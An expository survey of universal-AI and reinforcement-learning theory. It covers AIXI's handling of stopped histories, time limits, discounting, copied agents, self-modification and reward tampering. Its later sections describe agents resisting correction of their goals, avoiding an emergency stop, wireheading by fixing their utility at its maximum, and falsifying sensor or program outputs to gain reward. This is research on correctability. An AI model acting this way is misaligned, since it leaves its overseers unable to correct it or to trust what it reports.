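The estimates are correct on average. If a thousand agents started in each environment, about 349 in the risky one and all 1,000 in the safe one would survive ten steps. About 35 of these 1,349 would die at the next step, which matches the 2.6% risk that each agent estimates. But all of those deaths would occur in the risky environment, where the actual risk is 10%.

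An agent that avoids all danger doesn't become confident in this way. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so nothing it experiences counts against the belief that jumping would kill it. It expects to live forever only if it stays away from the cliff.

### Other values for histories that stop

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability generally corresponds to a chance of death. A program might stop when nothing has happened to the agent's hardware, and a program that simulates the hardware's destruction might go on producing blank observations. They suggest treating the missing probability as the agent's ignorance of what comes next, since some hypotheses have stopped making predictions.

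An agent that doesn't know how a history continues needs a rule for valuing the missing part, and Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic one. The agent values a history that stops as if the worst possible continuation followed. It calculates this value with the Choquet integral, which replaces the usual average when probabilities don't sum to 1. An older method, Solomonoff normalisation, instead scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

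The choice of rule can change the best policy. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a one-half chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always choosing the safe action | Value of always choosing the risky action |
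|---|---|---|
| Death, with a reward of 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The worst possible continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 |

An agent that treats the missing probability as death should avoid the risk, but the pessimistic agent should take it. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the pessimistic agent would receive 1 at every step even in the worst continuation.

If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation earns 0 forever, and the pessimistic rule gives the same values as death. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, while the pessimistic agent expects −1 at every step after the history stops. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the pessimistic agent's choices, because the constant is added to the rewards in the worst continuation too. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found therefore depends on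 fixing the value of the missing part at 0.

Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the values given by Wyeth and Hutter's rule ever more closely from below. The death reading generally doesn't have this technical advantage when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the work, Wyeth writes that the death reading still lacks sufficient justification. Other researchers still use a related idea, treating the missing probability as the chance that the sequence stops, as in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

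A designer can also set the value of stopping directly. Wyeth and Hutter's general version of AIXI accepts a utility function that assigns values to both endless histories and histories that stop. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can take a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t, without discounting. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

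### Time limits in training

Most training episodes end because the researcher's time runs out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls a real end "termination" and an interruption "truncation". Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of a state's value towards a target. For the last step of an episode, with reward r and final state s′, the target should be

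r, after a termination

r + γv(s′), after a truncation

where v(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from s′. Current software such as *rl-triton* (2026) applies both rules.

An agent trained with the wrong rule learns a different goal. Suppose a researcher stops the corridor robot after three steps. If the stop is a real end, always going left earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and always going right earns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the robot should go left. If the stop is an interruption, the discounted value of the final cell is added. Going left then has its usual value of 10 and going right has 1.62 + 0.729 × 20 = 16.2, so the robot should go right.

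Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot under both rules. When the limit of 300 steps was a real end and the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When the limit was treated as an interruption, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although its training episodes lasted only a few hundred steps.

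An agent with a real deadline also needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it is in a trap and receives a reward of −1 at every remaining step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent without a clock can't learn to do. If the deadline only interrupts a task that would otherwise continue, jumping is never worthwhile. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 1 by jumping but loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 in discounted later rewards.

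Ignoring the difference between a real end and an interruption can produce a policy that suits neither goal. In a small grid world, one corner was worth 50, the opposite corner was worth 20, each move cost 1 and episodes lasted three steps. An agent with a clock learned to go to the nearer rewarding corner if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay put. An agent that treated the limit as an interruption learned to head for the corner worth 50 from anywhere. The standard agent, which treated the limit as a real end but had no clock, always set off for the nearer rewarding corner, even when it couldn't arrive in time.

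*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that time limits can also spoil potential-based shaping. When the corridor episode really ends after three steps, going left is better by 2.71 to 1.62. Under the shaped rewards from earlier, going right still earns 16.2 and looks far better, because the episode ends before the robot loses the bonus for being in the right-hand cell. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode restores the original ranking. But if only reaching the goal earns reward, all unsuccessful attempts then get the same return, so the agent can no longer tell from the shaping which attempts came closest.

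Sometimes a person ends the episode. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied a simulated moon lander with an emergency stop. In one experiment, they recorded each stop as a termination and set the reward to 0 throughout further training. The lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its rate of successful landings collapsed, even though it had nothing new to learn and should have kept its old policy. They explain that the policy can't collect any more reward once the episode ends, so the ending acts as a penalty. They fix this by recording the stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still counts the value of the next state. This is a single simulated task, but it shows a learned policy avoiding a stop because of how the stop was recorded, without any reasoning about death.

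The same choice affects how researchers judge a finished robot. If they count every attempt that ran out of time as a failure, a robot that was about to succeed gets the same score as one that was stuck. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls this "truncation bias".

### Earlier and later selves

A discount factor can represent a chance of death. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that a discount factor of 0.9 suits an agent that has a 10% chance of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea to enforce constraints. When the agent violates one, the method multiplies the discount factor γ by a continuation probability, such as exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, which reduces the weight of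 all later rewards. As with the shutdown button, this deters an agent only if it expects its later rewards to be positive.

A constant γ is not the only way to discount, and some alternatives make an agent disagree with its own earlier plans. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, the same people would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of n days a weight of 1/(1 + κn), can explain this. With κ = 0.2, the values are as follows:

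| When the person chooses | $100 | $110, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days ahead | 100/7 = 14.29 | 110/7.2 = 15.28 |
| On the day | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.67 |

With a constant discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 99% as much as $100 today, and $110 in 31 days is worth 99% as much as $100 in 30 days. *Being serious about non-commitment* explains that a constant discount rate prevents preference reversals because delaying both options equally doesn't change which is better. It also applies the problem of reversals to governments, where the person who has to carry out a plan may not be the one who made it.

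Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which ways of discounting are time-consistent, meaning that the agent never has a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

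For the two selves always to agree on the best plan, the later self must weigh future rewards in the same proportions as the first self did. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive factor doesn't change which plan is best. It is also necessary, because if the two selves weighed two future dates in different proportions, some pair of rewards on those dates would make them disagree.

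Suppose the weights also depend only on the delay, so that d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t). Together with the condition, this gives d(1, t) = α(2) · d(1, t + 1), which means that each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. That is ordinary discounting with a constant γ, and the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 that it is the only consistent rule of this kind. Other rules are consistent if they attach the weights to dates. An agent that counts every reward equally until step 1,000 and ignores the rest will keep to its plans. (The step-by-step discounts in Bowling and colleagues' theorem are consistent too, since a step that has already happened scales everything after it by the same factor.)

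An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is inconsistent and can do badly, as an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. The agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it counts only the current step and the next, it prefers to wait for the 2/3. One step later, it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting in this way without ever collecting the reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 values collecting at the first four steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at the third step and does. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss from inconsistency, by the first self's standards, is at most the sum of the differences between successive selves' weights, so small inconsistencies such as rounding errors do little harm.

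An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for that. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) contrasts a smoker who always intends to quit later, and so never quits, with a "sophisticated" agent that chooses only plans its later selves will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a series of players in a game, one for each step. In their example, the first player can take a reward of 4 immediately, or accept 1 and let the second player choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8, the sequence 1, 3 at 5, and the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9. It prefers the last, but the second player gives its two remaining steps weights of 3 and 1, and so would take the immediate 3, by 9 to 6. The first player should therefore take the 4, though it would do better still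 if it could give up a little reward to bind the second player.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under mild assumptions, there is always at least one plan that no player has a reason to abandon, but there may be several. The agent that looked only two steps ahead has two. In the first it is willing to collect at odd-numbered steps, which yields 1/2, and in the second at even-numbered steps, which yields 2/3. The first player can choose the second plan by waiting one step, but in general it is unclear how the players would settle on a plan, which Lattimore and Hutter regard as another reason to use consistent discounting from the start.

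## An agent that can be copied or moved to another body

The later selves in Lattimore and Hutter's game act one after another, so each future step belongs to exactly one of them. But someone can copy a computer program and its memory to a second machine and leave both running, and each will receive its own rewards. An instruction to maximise future reward doesn't specify which of these rewards the original program should count.

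*The Multi-Slot Framework*, a conference talk (Orseau, 2014), illustrates the problem with an offer in which a person goes to sleep in a grey room and an automated process duplicates them overnight. One copy wakes up in a blue room and gets $100,000. The other goes to a red room, where the process painlessly kills it. Whether to accept depends on which copy the person regards as their future self. In a second version, the person has already gone through this on 1,000 nights, unwillingly and without payment, and has woken up in the blue room every time. Anyone still alive to consider the offer would have the same record, so it offers little reassurance.

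### Slots

*Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014) and a companion paper set out the mathematics. Agents occupy slots, which are places that can each hold one agent, such as a robot body or a computer. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the environment copies agents from slot to slot, and the agent in each occupied slot then receives an observation that includes a reward.

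The environment keeps an agent in place by copying it to its own slot, moves it by copying it only to a different slot, and deletes it by making no copy. A copy inherits the original's whole history, and no agent can see the number of its slot. Orseau also assumes that agents in different slots never affect one another, because it was an open problem how agents as capable as AIXI could predict each other.

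With only one slot, an agent's future observations are simply the ones that arrive there. With several, the value function has to specify whose observations count. Suppose the environment is about to copy a robot from slot 1 to slots 1, 2 and 3, where the next rewards will be 5, 7 and 0. Elsewhere, an unrelated robot that happens to have exactly the same history will get 12. Some of Orseau's candidate definitions give the following values for the next step:

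| Whose observations count | Value of the next step |
|---|---|
| Whoever is in the robot's present slot | 5 |
| Whoever is in the slot numbered with the t-th prime at step t (slot 2 at step 1) | 7 |
| All the robot's copies, with equal weights | 4 |
| The copy with the lowest reward | 0 |
| All agents with the same history, related or not, with equal weights | 6 |

Orseau also lists the first copy only, every agent that shares an ancestor with the robot, and every agent that has ever produced the action sequence 11011. Few people would choose the prime numbers or 11011 as a criterion of identity, but both give a well-defined quantity to maximise.

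### Copy-centred and slot-centred agents

Orseau studies two kinds of agent in detail. One, the copy-centred agent, counts the rewards of all its copies. It gives equal weights to the copies made at each step, and the weights add up to 1. If every copy had a weight of 1 instead, the total could be infinite. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the number of copies doubled at every step, the combined weight of the rewards t steps ahead would be 1.8ᵗ, which grows without limit. Orseau describes the equal weights as an arbitrary choice.

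A slot-centred agent counts only the reward that arrives in one slot. In the static version, the slot never changes, and Orseau compares the slot to a bank account. All the agent's copies, wherever they are, try to increase the balance of that one account. In the dynamic version, the agent counts the reward in the slot it currently occupies, and it has to estimate which slot that is from its history.

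This estimate can cause a conflict between an agent and its successors. Suppose the environment is about to copy a dynamic slot-centred agent from slot 1 to slots 1 and 2, and will give both copies the same observations. The original counts only reward in slot 1. Neither copy will know which slot it is in, so each will give both slots equal weight. The original must therefore plan for a successor in slot 1 that will give up reward there to increase reward in slot 2, much as an agent with inconsistent discounting must plan for successors that disagree with it.

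### Moving by cut and paste

In Orseau's first experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′ or let the environment move it to the next slot for a reward of R. There is only ever one agent. We assume for now that it knows how the environment works.

For the copy-centred agent, the future after this step has the same value V whichever action it takes:

stay: R′ + γV

move: R + γV

So it moves whenever R is greater than R′. The slot-centred agent stays whenever R′ is positive, however large R is, because no reward arrives in the slot it counts after it leaves, which makes moving worth 0 to it.

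### Copying first and deleting afterwards

The second experiment differs only in what happens when the agent agrees to go. The environment puts one copy in the next slot, with a reward of R, and leaves another in the old slot, with a reward of 0. One step later it deletes the copy in the old slot, whatever that copy does.

The slot-centred agent still refuses. The copy-centred agent gives each copy a weight of one half. Let W be the value of agreeing every time. The copy in the new slot gets R and then faces the same choice again, while the one left behind gets nothing:

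W = ½(R + γW) + ½ × 0, so W = R/(2 − γ)

Staying every time is worth R′/(1 − γ). Agreeing is therefore better when

R > R′ × (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

| γ | How many times larger than R′ the reward R must be |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 3 |
| 0.9 | more than 11 |
| 0.99 | more than 101 |

The case of γ = 0.9 and R′ = 1 shows why R must be so large before the agent agrees. Staying forever gives a return of 10. If the agent agrees once and then stays, the copy in the new slot gets R now and 9 in discounted later rewards, and half of that is (R + 9)/2. This is more than 10 only if R is more than 11. R has to make up for the loss of half of the agent's whole future reward, and that loss is larger for a more patient agent.

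The copy-centred agent would require the same reward for a cut-and-paste move that destroyed it half the time, because the equation for W would be the same. Many people would distinguish the two cases, because a copy with everything the original knew certainly survives in one, while the other may leave no survivor. The agent ignores this difference because it averages over copies in the same way as it averages over chance outcomes.

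The figure of 11 depends on Orseau's arbitrary choice of equal weights as well as on γ. If the copy that carries on had a weight of 0.9 and the doomed one 0.1, an R of about 2.1 would be enough for the agent to agree at γ = 0.9. If each copy had a weight of 1, the doomed copy would not affect the total, and the agent would agree whenever R was greater than R′, as in the first experiment.

### What a learning agent can find out about its copies

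Standard AIXI has to learn the environment's rules, and its formula doesn't mention slots. Orseau proves that in both experiments, however small the difference between R and R′, there are histories after which AIXI chooses whichever reward is larger. After such a history, it will agree to the second procedure for a slightly higher reward, whereas the copy-centred agent would want eleven times as much.

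The reason is that AIXI never expects to be the copy that the environment deletes. Suppose an agent has agreed ten times, and each time the environment made a copy that received 0 and deleted it a step later. At the eleventh offer, the agent remembers ten rewards of R and no zeros, so it confidently predicts another R. Yet one of the two agents that result from its choice will get 0, with the same ten rewards in its memory. Orseau compares this to the anthropic principle, since only an agent that survived the earlier rounds can choose. AIXI's growing confidence that it won't die has a similar cause.

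An agent can learn even less than this from its history. Orseau describes an environment that duplicates every agent at every step and shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After 20 steps there are about a million agents, and between them they have seen every possible sequence of 20 zeros and ones. For any deterministic world that sends a 0 or 1 at each step, exactly one of these agents has seen what it would have seen in that world. If that world were a chess game, the agent might have every reason to think it was playing chess, although its moves had no effect on anything it saw.

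Orseau expects a learner that considers all computable environments to act much as AIXI does, even if it has a copy-centred or slot-centred value function, because an ordinary world without copies explains the learner's history just as well. Orseau therefore restricts the learners to variants of the copy-then-delete experiment that differ in which slots the copies go to. The copy-centred learner then behaves exactly like the copy-centred agent that knows the rules.

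Orseau proves that if R and R′ are equal and someone forces the static slot-centred learner to follow a fixed rule for long enough, such as always agreeing or never agreeing, the learner will then keep to that rule forever.

This happens because the learner ignores every world in which it has already left its slot, since nothing there has any value for it. In the remaining worlds, its habit has so far kept it in the slot, but in some of them breaking the habit would send it elsewhere. For example, if γ is 0.9 and both rewards are 1, staying in the slot is worth 10. If the learner sees a 0.1% risk of leaving the slot by keeping the habit and a 5% risk by breaking it, the habit is worth about 9.99 and the alternative at most about 9.5. Its designer defined it by a slot, but in practice its past behaviour determines what it treats as staying itself. For the person who has woken up in the blue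 room 1,000 times, the corresponding policy would be to keep accepting.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Orseau takes the question of teleportation from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of Parfit's stories, a machine on Earth records the exact state of a traveller's body while destroying it, and another machine builds a replica on Mars. In a variant, the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth with a damaged heart and a few days to live, while the replica lives on. The two stories correspond closely to the two experiments.

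Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, rather than whether the replica would really be the same person. The replica has this continuity, so on his view destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. He also considered a person who divides into two, and thought that having two continuers could hardly be as bad as having none.

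The copy-centred agent comes closer to Parfit's view than the slot-centred one. It agrees with him about cut and paste but not about the doomed duplicate, a case it treats as the loss of half its future. Orseau mentions two interpretations of the agent's weights. The agent may care about all its copies equally, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but if the weights express concern, it's harder to see why a second copy should halve the concern for the first. The formula is the same in both interpretations, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which is right.

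Orseau proposes using such experiments to investigate identity, arguing that if a rational agent refuses a reward, the procedure must fail to preserve its identity, because the agent that gets the reward isn't the one that acts. The copy-centred agent is a counterexample. At γ = 0.9 it refuses ten times the usual reward and accepts twelve times, but whether someone survives a procedure can't depend on the size of the reward. The slot-centred agent's refusal isn't good evidence either, since it follows directly from its designer's definition. The theorems show what each definition commits an agent to. Someone who finds a threshold of 11 times the usual reward absurd has a reason to reject equal weights, but that reason comes from their own view of survival.

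### Designers have to draw the boundaries

Conitzer (2019) argues in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that people who build AI systems must specify where one agent ends and another begins, just as they specify what the agents maximise. For people, this question rarely comes up outside philosophy.

Conitzer's main example is a self-driving car. All cars of one make may receive the same software updates, based on data from the whole fleet, which makes it awkward to think of each car as a separate agent. But an owner may expect the car to put its passengers' safety first and to keep its location private. If it does neither, fewer people may buy one, so a fleet of "selfish" cars could prevent more deaths overall because more people would use them. The agent's boundaries needn't be the same for every purpose, since cars could make selfish decisions while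 sharing all their data, or altruistic decisions while sharing very little.

Sometimes it is natural to maximise reward for the team of copies as a whole. Suppose a robot completes a task 60% of the time, success is worth 1 however many robots achieve it, and each robot costs 0.1 to run. One robot yields 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average. Two that succeed or fail independently yield 0.84 − 0.2 = 0.64, and three yield slightly less than that, so the owner should run two. If the two robots share the proceeds equally, each gets 0.32, which is less than the 0.5 that one robot gets alone. A copy-centred agent that averages over its copies would therefore not make the second one.

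Memory also affects where one agent ends and another begins. Conitzer suggests that when two parts of a system share no information, or a machine wipes its memory before serving a new user, it can make sense to count several agents. Designers may want this separation for privacy, but it makes it harder to decide what an agent should believe. Suppose a car's AI intervenes only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI has to intervene, some philosophers would put the probability that the driver is careful at 1/2, because half of all drivers are careful. Others would say 1/3, because only one intervention in three involves a careful driver. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a drug makes someone forget having woken up before. Orseau's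 formula for estimating the current slot is consistent with the 1/3 answer. If a coin toss decides whether a second slot holds an agent with the same history, the formula gives an agent a 1/3 chance of being in the second slot, while the reasoning behind 1/2 gives 1/4.

The right belief depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose a careful driver needs correcting once and a careless driver twice. A gentle correction does 3 units of good with a careful driver and none with a careless one, while a firm correction does 2 units of good with a careless driver and none with a careful one. For one driver of each kind, being gentle does 3 units of good in total and being firm does 4. An AI that assigns probability 1/2 to the driver being careful and considers only the present correction expects 1.5 units from being gentle and 1 from being firm, so it wrongly chooses to be gentle. If it assigns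 probability 1/3 instead, it expects 1 unit from being gentle and 1.33 from being firm, and chooses correctly. It also chooses correctly if it keeps the probability at 1/2 but takes into account that it would act the same way both times with a careless driver, because it then expects 1.5 units from being gentle and 2 from being firm.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an act brings about. Under evidential decision theory, it also considers whatever the act is evidence for, such as the agent making the same choice on another occasion. Conitzer cites a proof by the philosopher Ray Briggs that, in a certain class of settings, an agent will not accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss if it assigns a probability of 1/3 and reasons causally, or assigns 1/2 and reasons evidentially. Conitzer found that evidential reasoners can be led to accept such bets in a slightly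 broader class of settings.

Conitzer offers a research agenda but no general rule for drawing boundaries. The question also arises in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a court has to establish which AI agent caused a harm before anyone can be held responsible for it, and that these agents can copy themselves, split and merge.

### Cooperating with a copy without valuing its reward

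Orseau's copies never meet. When similar agents do meet, each has reason to predict what the other will do, and may be able to do so from its own behaviour. Conitzer imagines two cars of the same make passing each other, each of which can drive aggressively or defensively. Each car does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both drove defensively than if both drove aggressively. Since they run the same algorithm, they will make the same choice.

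*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) develops a theory of agents that reason in this way. Its "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, whereas a standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. The embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and learns from both. When it considers an action, it estimates which universes would contain an agent that acted like that, and what the other agents in those universes would do.

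They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the opponent is an exact copy, which will make the same choice, and let q be the probability that an unrelated opponent cooperates. The expected rewards are

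cooperate: 2p + (1 − p) × 2q

defect: p + (1 − p) × (1 + 2q)

The difference is 2p − 1 whatever the value of q, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. A standard agent doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. It expects the opponent to behave the same way whatever it does, so it always expects to get 1 more by defecting.

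Agents can also discover that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Suppose each begins with a 20% belief that the other is a copy. If the other is not a copy, the agent believes there is a 10% chance that it always defects and a 90% chance that it chooses at random. Both agents start by defecting. A copy was certain to defect too, while an unrelated opponent might have cooperated, so each agent's belief that the other is a copy rises from 20% to 31% after one round, 43% after two and 54% after three. From the fourth round on, both cooperate. If they had thought that half of all unrelated opponents always defect, they would have defected forever, because the evidence that they were copies would never have been strong enough.

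The initial belief is therefore crucial, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it should be high. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and AIXI gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Their argument also requires the agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, including the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts together. This version doesn't meet the requirement, and it fails to learn from some sequences. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that does meet it, though no computer could run it.

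Each embedded agent maximises only its own reward, although this cooperation may look like the behaviour of a copy-centred agent. Suppose an agent can take 1 for itself or give 5 to its copy, and the copy has no choice to make. An agent that weights both copies' rewards equally values taking at 0.5 and giving at 2.5, so it gives. The embedded agent values taking at 1 and giving at 0, so it takes the 1. If the copy faces the same choice at the same time, the embedded agent also gives, because it expects to receive 5 in return.

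In the prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of agent cooperate with a copy, but for different reasons. An agent that weights its own and its copy's rewards equally scores 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting if the copy cooperates, and 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the copy defects. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to predict the copy's choice. The embedded agent cooperates because it predicts that the copy will reason as it does, and it would cooperate just as readily with a stranger it expected to reason the same way. A designer who wants copies to help each other therefore has to decide whether that help should depend on what the agent expects in return.

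Causal decision theorists reject the embedded agent's reasoning because the agent's choice does not affect its opponent's. Conitzer has also argued against evidential decision theory, but feels there is something right about its answer for the two cars. A programmer who writes the software for both cars can avoid the dispute, since a single decision makes both cars defensive. The dispute matters more when separate designers produce similar agents, or when agents work out their own strategies. Meulemans and colleagues expect such similarities to be common among AI agents built on the same underlying model, and *The Artificial Self* argues that AIs that people can copy or simulate have to plan differently from humans even with the same goals. It is an open question whether systems trained by current methods would approximate the theory's ideal reasoning.

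An embedded agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck in its usual policy. It may believe that departing from the policy would show that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs and never finds out whether the belief is true. Orseau's slot-centred learner got stuck in much the same way, but it was avoiding the loss of its slot.

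## An agent that can rewrite its own goals

A copy starts out with the same goals as the original, but an agent that can edit its own program could leave a successor with different goals. The instruction to maximise future reward then also doesn't specify whether to judge the future by the agent's present goals or its later ones.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a future self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of three ways of defining the agent's value function.

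In one model of a self-modifying agent, each action has two parts: one acts on the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. A Q-learning agent, for example, chooses different actions as it gains experience, but the rule that determines its action after each possible history stays the same.

Suppose a robot has two steps left and γ is 0.9. Its utility function gives 1 for completing a job and 0 otherwise, and it completes a job 80% of the time when it works. At the first step, it can also replace this function with one that always gives 1. Working is no better than resting under the new function, so assume the robot would then rest at the second step.

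A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present function and assumes that it will go on following its present policy, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts how the change will affect its behaviour. In symbols, the value of an action is

hedonistic: E[ uₜ₊₁ + γV(present policy) ]

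ignorant: E[ uₜ + γV(present policy) ]

realistic: E[ uₜ + γV(next policy) ]

For the ignorant and realistic agents, uₜ also scores all the later steps inside V.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 | Keep |

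### What the theorems say and assume

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always do best by switching to a utility function that gives 1 for everything. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an endless future, this gives a discounted total of 10, the most any policy could get. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The agent uses the bug to set its utility to 1 permanently, and from then on it only has to make sure nobody changes it back.

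For an ignorant agent, the choice of modification makes no difference to a policy's value, so the agent could damage its own circuits without expecting to lose anything.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally according to the original utility function. The proof proceeds by induction, starting from an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act badly after some percept. Every percept has some chance of occurring, so this successor has a lower expected value than one that would always act well, and an optimal agent won't choose it. The agent may still make changes that don't affect its choices, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that result also holds for ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal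 policy of a realistic agent.

The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification will do. It also assumes "modification-independence", which means that the utility function's output does not depend directly on modifications, and that a modification can affect the world only by changing what the agent does in it.

Even where these assumptions hold, preserving a goal is good only if the goal is. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly chosen utility function. If the designers intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent would want to stop learning. It might also remove its own tendency to explore, since random actions usually lower expected utility.

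### Accepting correction

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines the same choice in an MDP. In practice, a reward function is a program on a computer, and a capable agent might be able to alter it or influence how people update it.

In one example, an agent can push two rocks and one diamond into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards only rocks. The agent can change the function by stepping on certain tiles, and if it passes the user, the user corrects the function. A standard agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it makes the function reward both kinds of object and pushes all three into the goal area.

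Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem while designing an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code. He had the agent score predicted futures with its current reward function. The agent can still treat later changes to that function in two ways. If it takes them into account, it acts to keep its future self collecting rocks, so it avoids both the user and the tiles. If it ignores them, it plans as if its current function will never change, so it has no reason to step on the tiles or detour around the user. The user then corrects the function, and the agent collects the diamond.

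The agent that takes changes into account is the same as the realistic agent, and the one that ignores them calculates like the ignorant agent. The 2016 paper treats the ignorant agent's indifference as a danger, while the 2019 paper uses it to make an agent correctable. The two-step robot shows how both can be right. Suppose a programmer is about to change the robot's function so that it will rest, and the robot would lose 0.1 in work by avoiding the programmer. The realistic robot expects 1.42 if it avoids the programmer and 0.8 if it doesn't, so it avoids the programmer. The ignorant robot also expects 1.42 from avoiding the programmer, but it expects 1.52 otherwise, so it lets the programmer make the change. But if the threat were a loose cable that would scramble its function, the ignorant robot wouldn't give up 0.1 to prevent that either. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between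 the designs depends on whether protection from accidents or openness to correction matters more.

Both designs need the reward function to score states of the world and to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that takes later changes into account could also tamper with the function to see how the user reacts, since the reaction might reveal something useful about the world.

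The agent that ignores later changes can't prepare for them, so it might fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. A third design treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. In the example, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcibly interrogate people to learn their preferences. It might also disregard a valid correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

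### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify the information that goes into it, as with the covered camera and the delusion box. A self-driving car could do the same by exploiting a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule out a chess player that refuses to change its utility function but alters the chess program to report wins. If the function scores only what the program reports, preserving it gives the agent a reason to alter the program.

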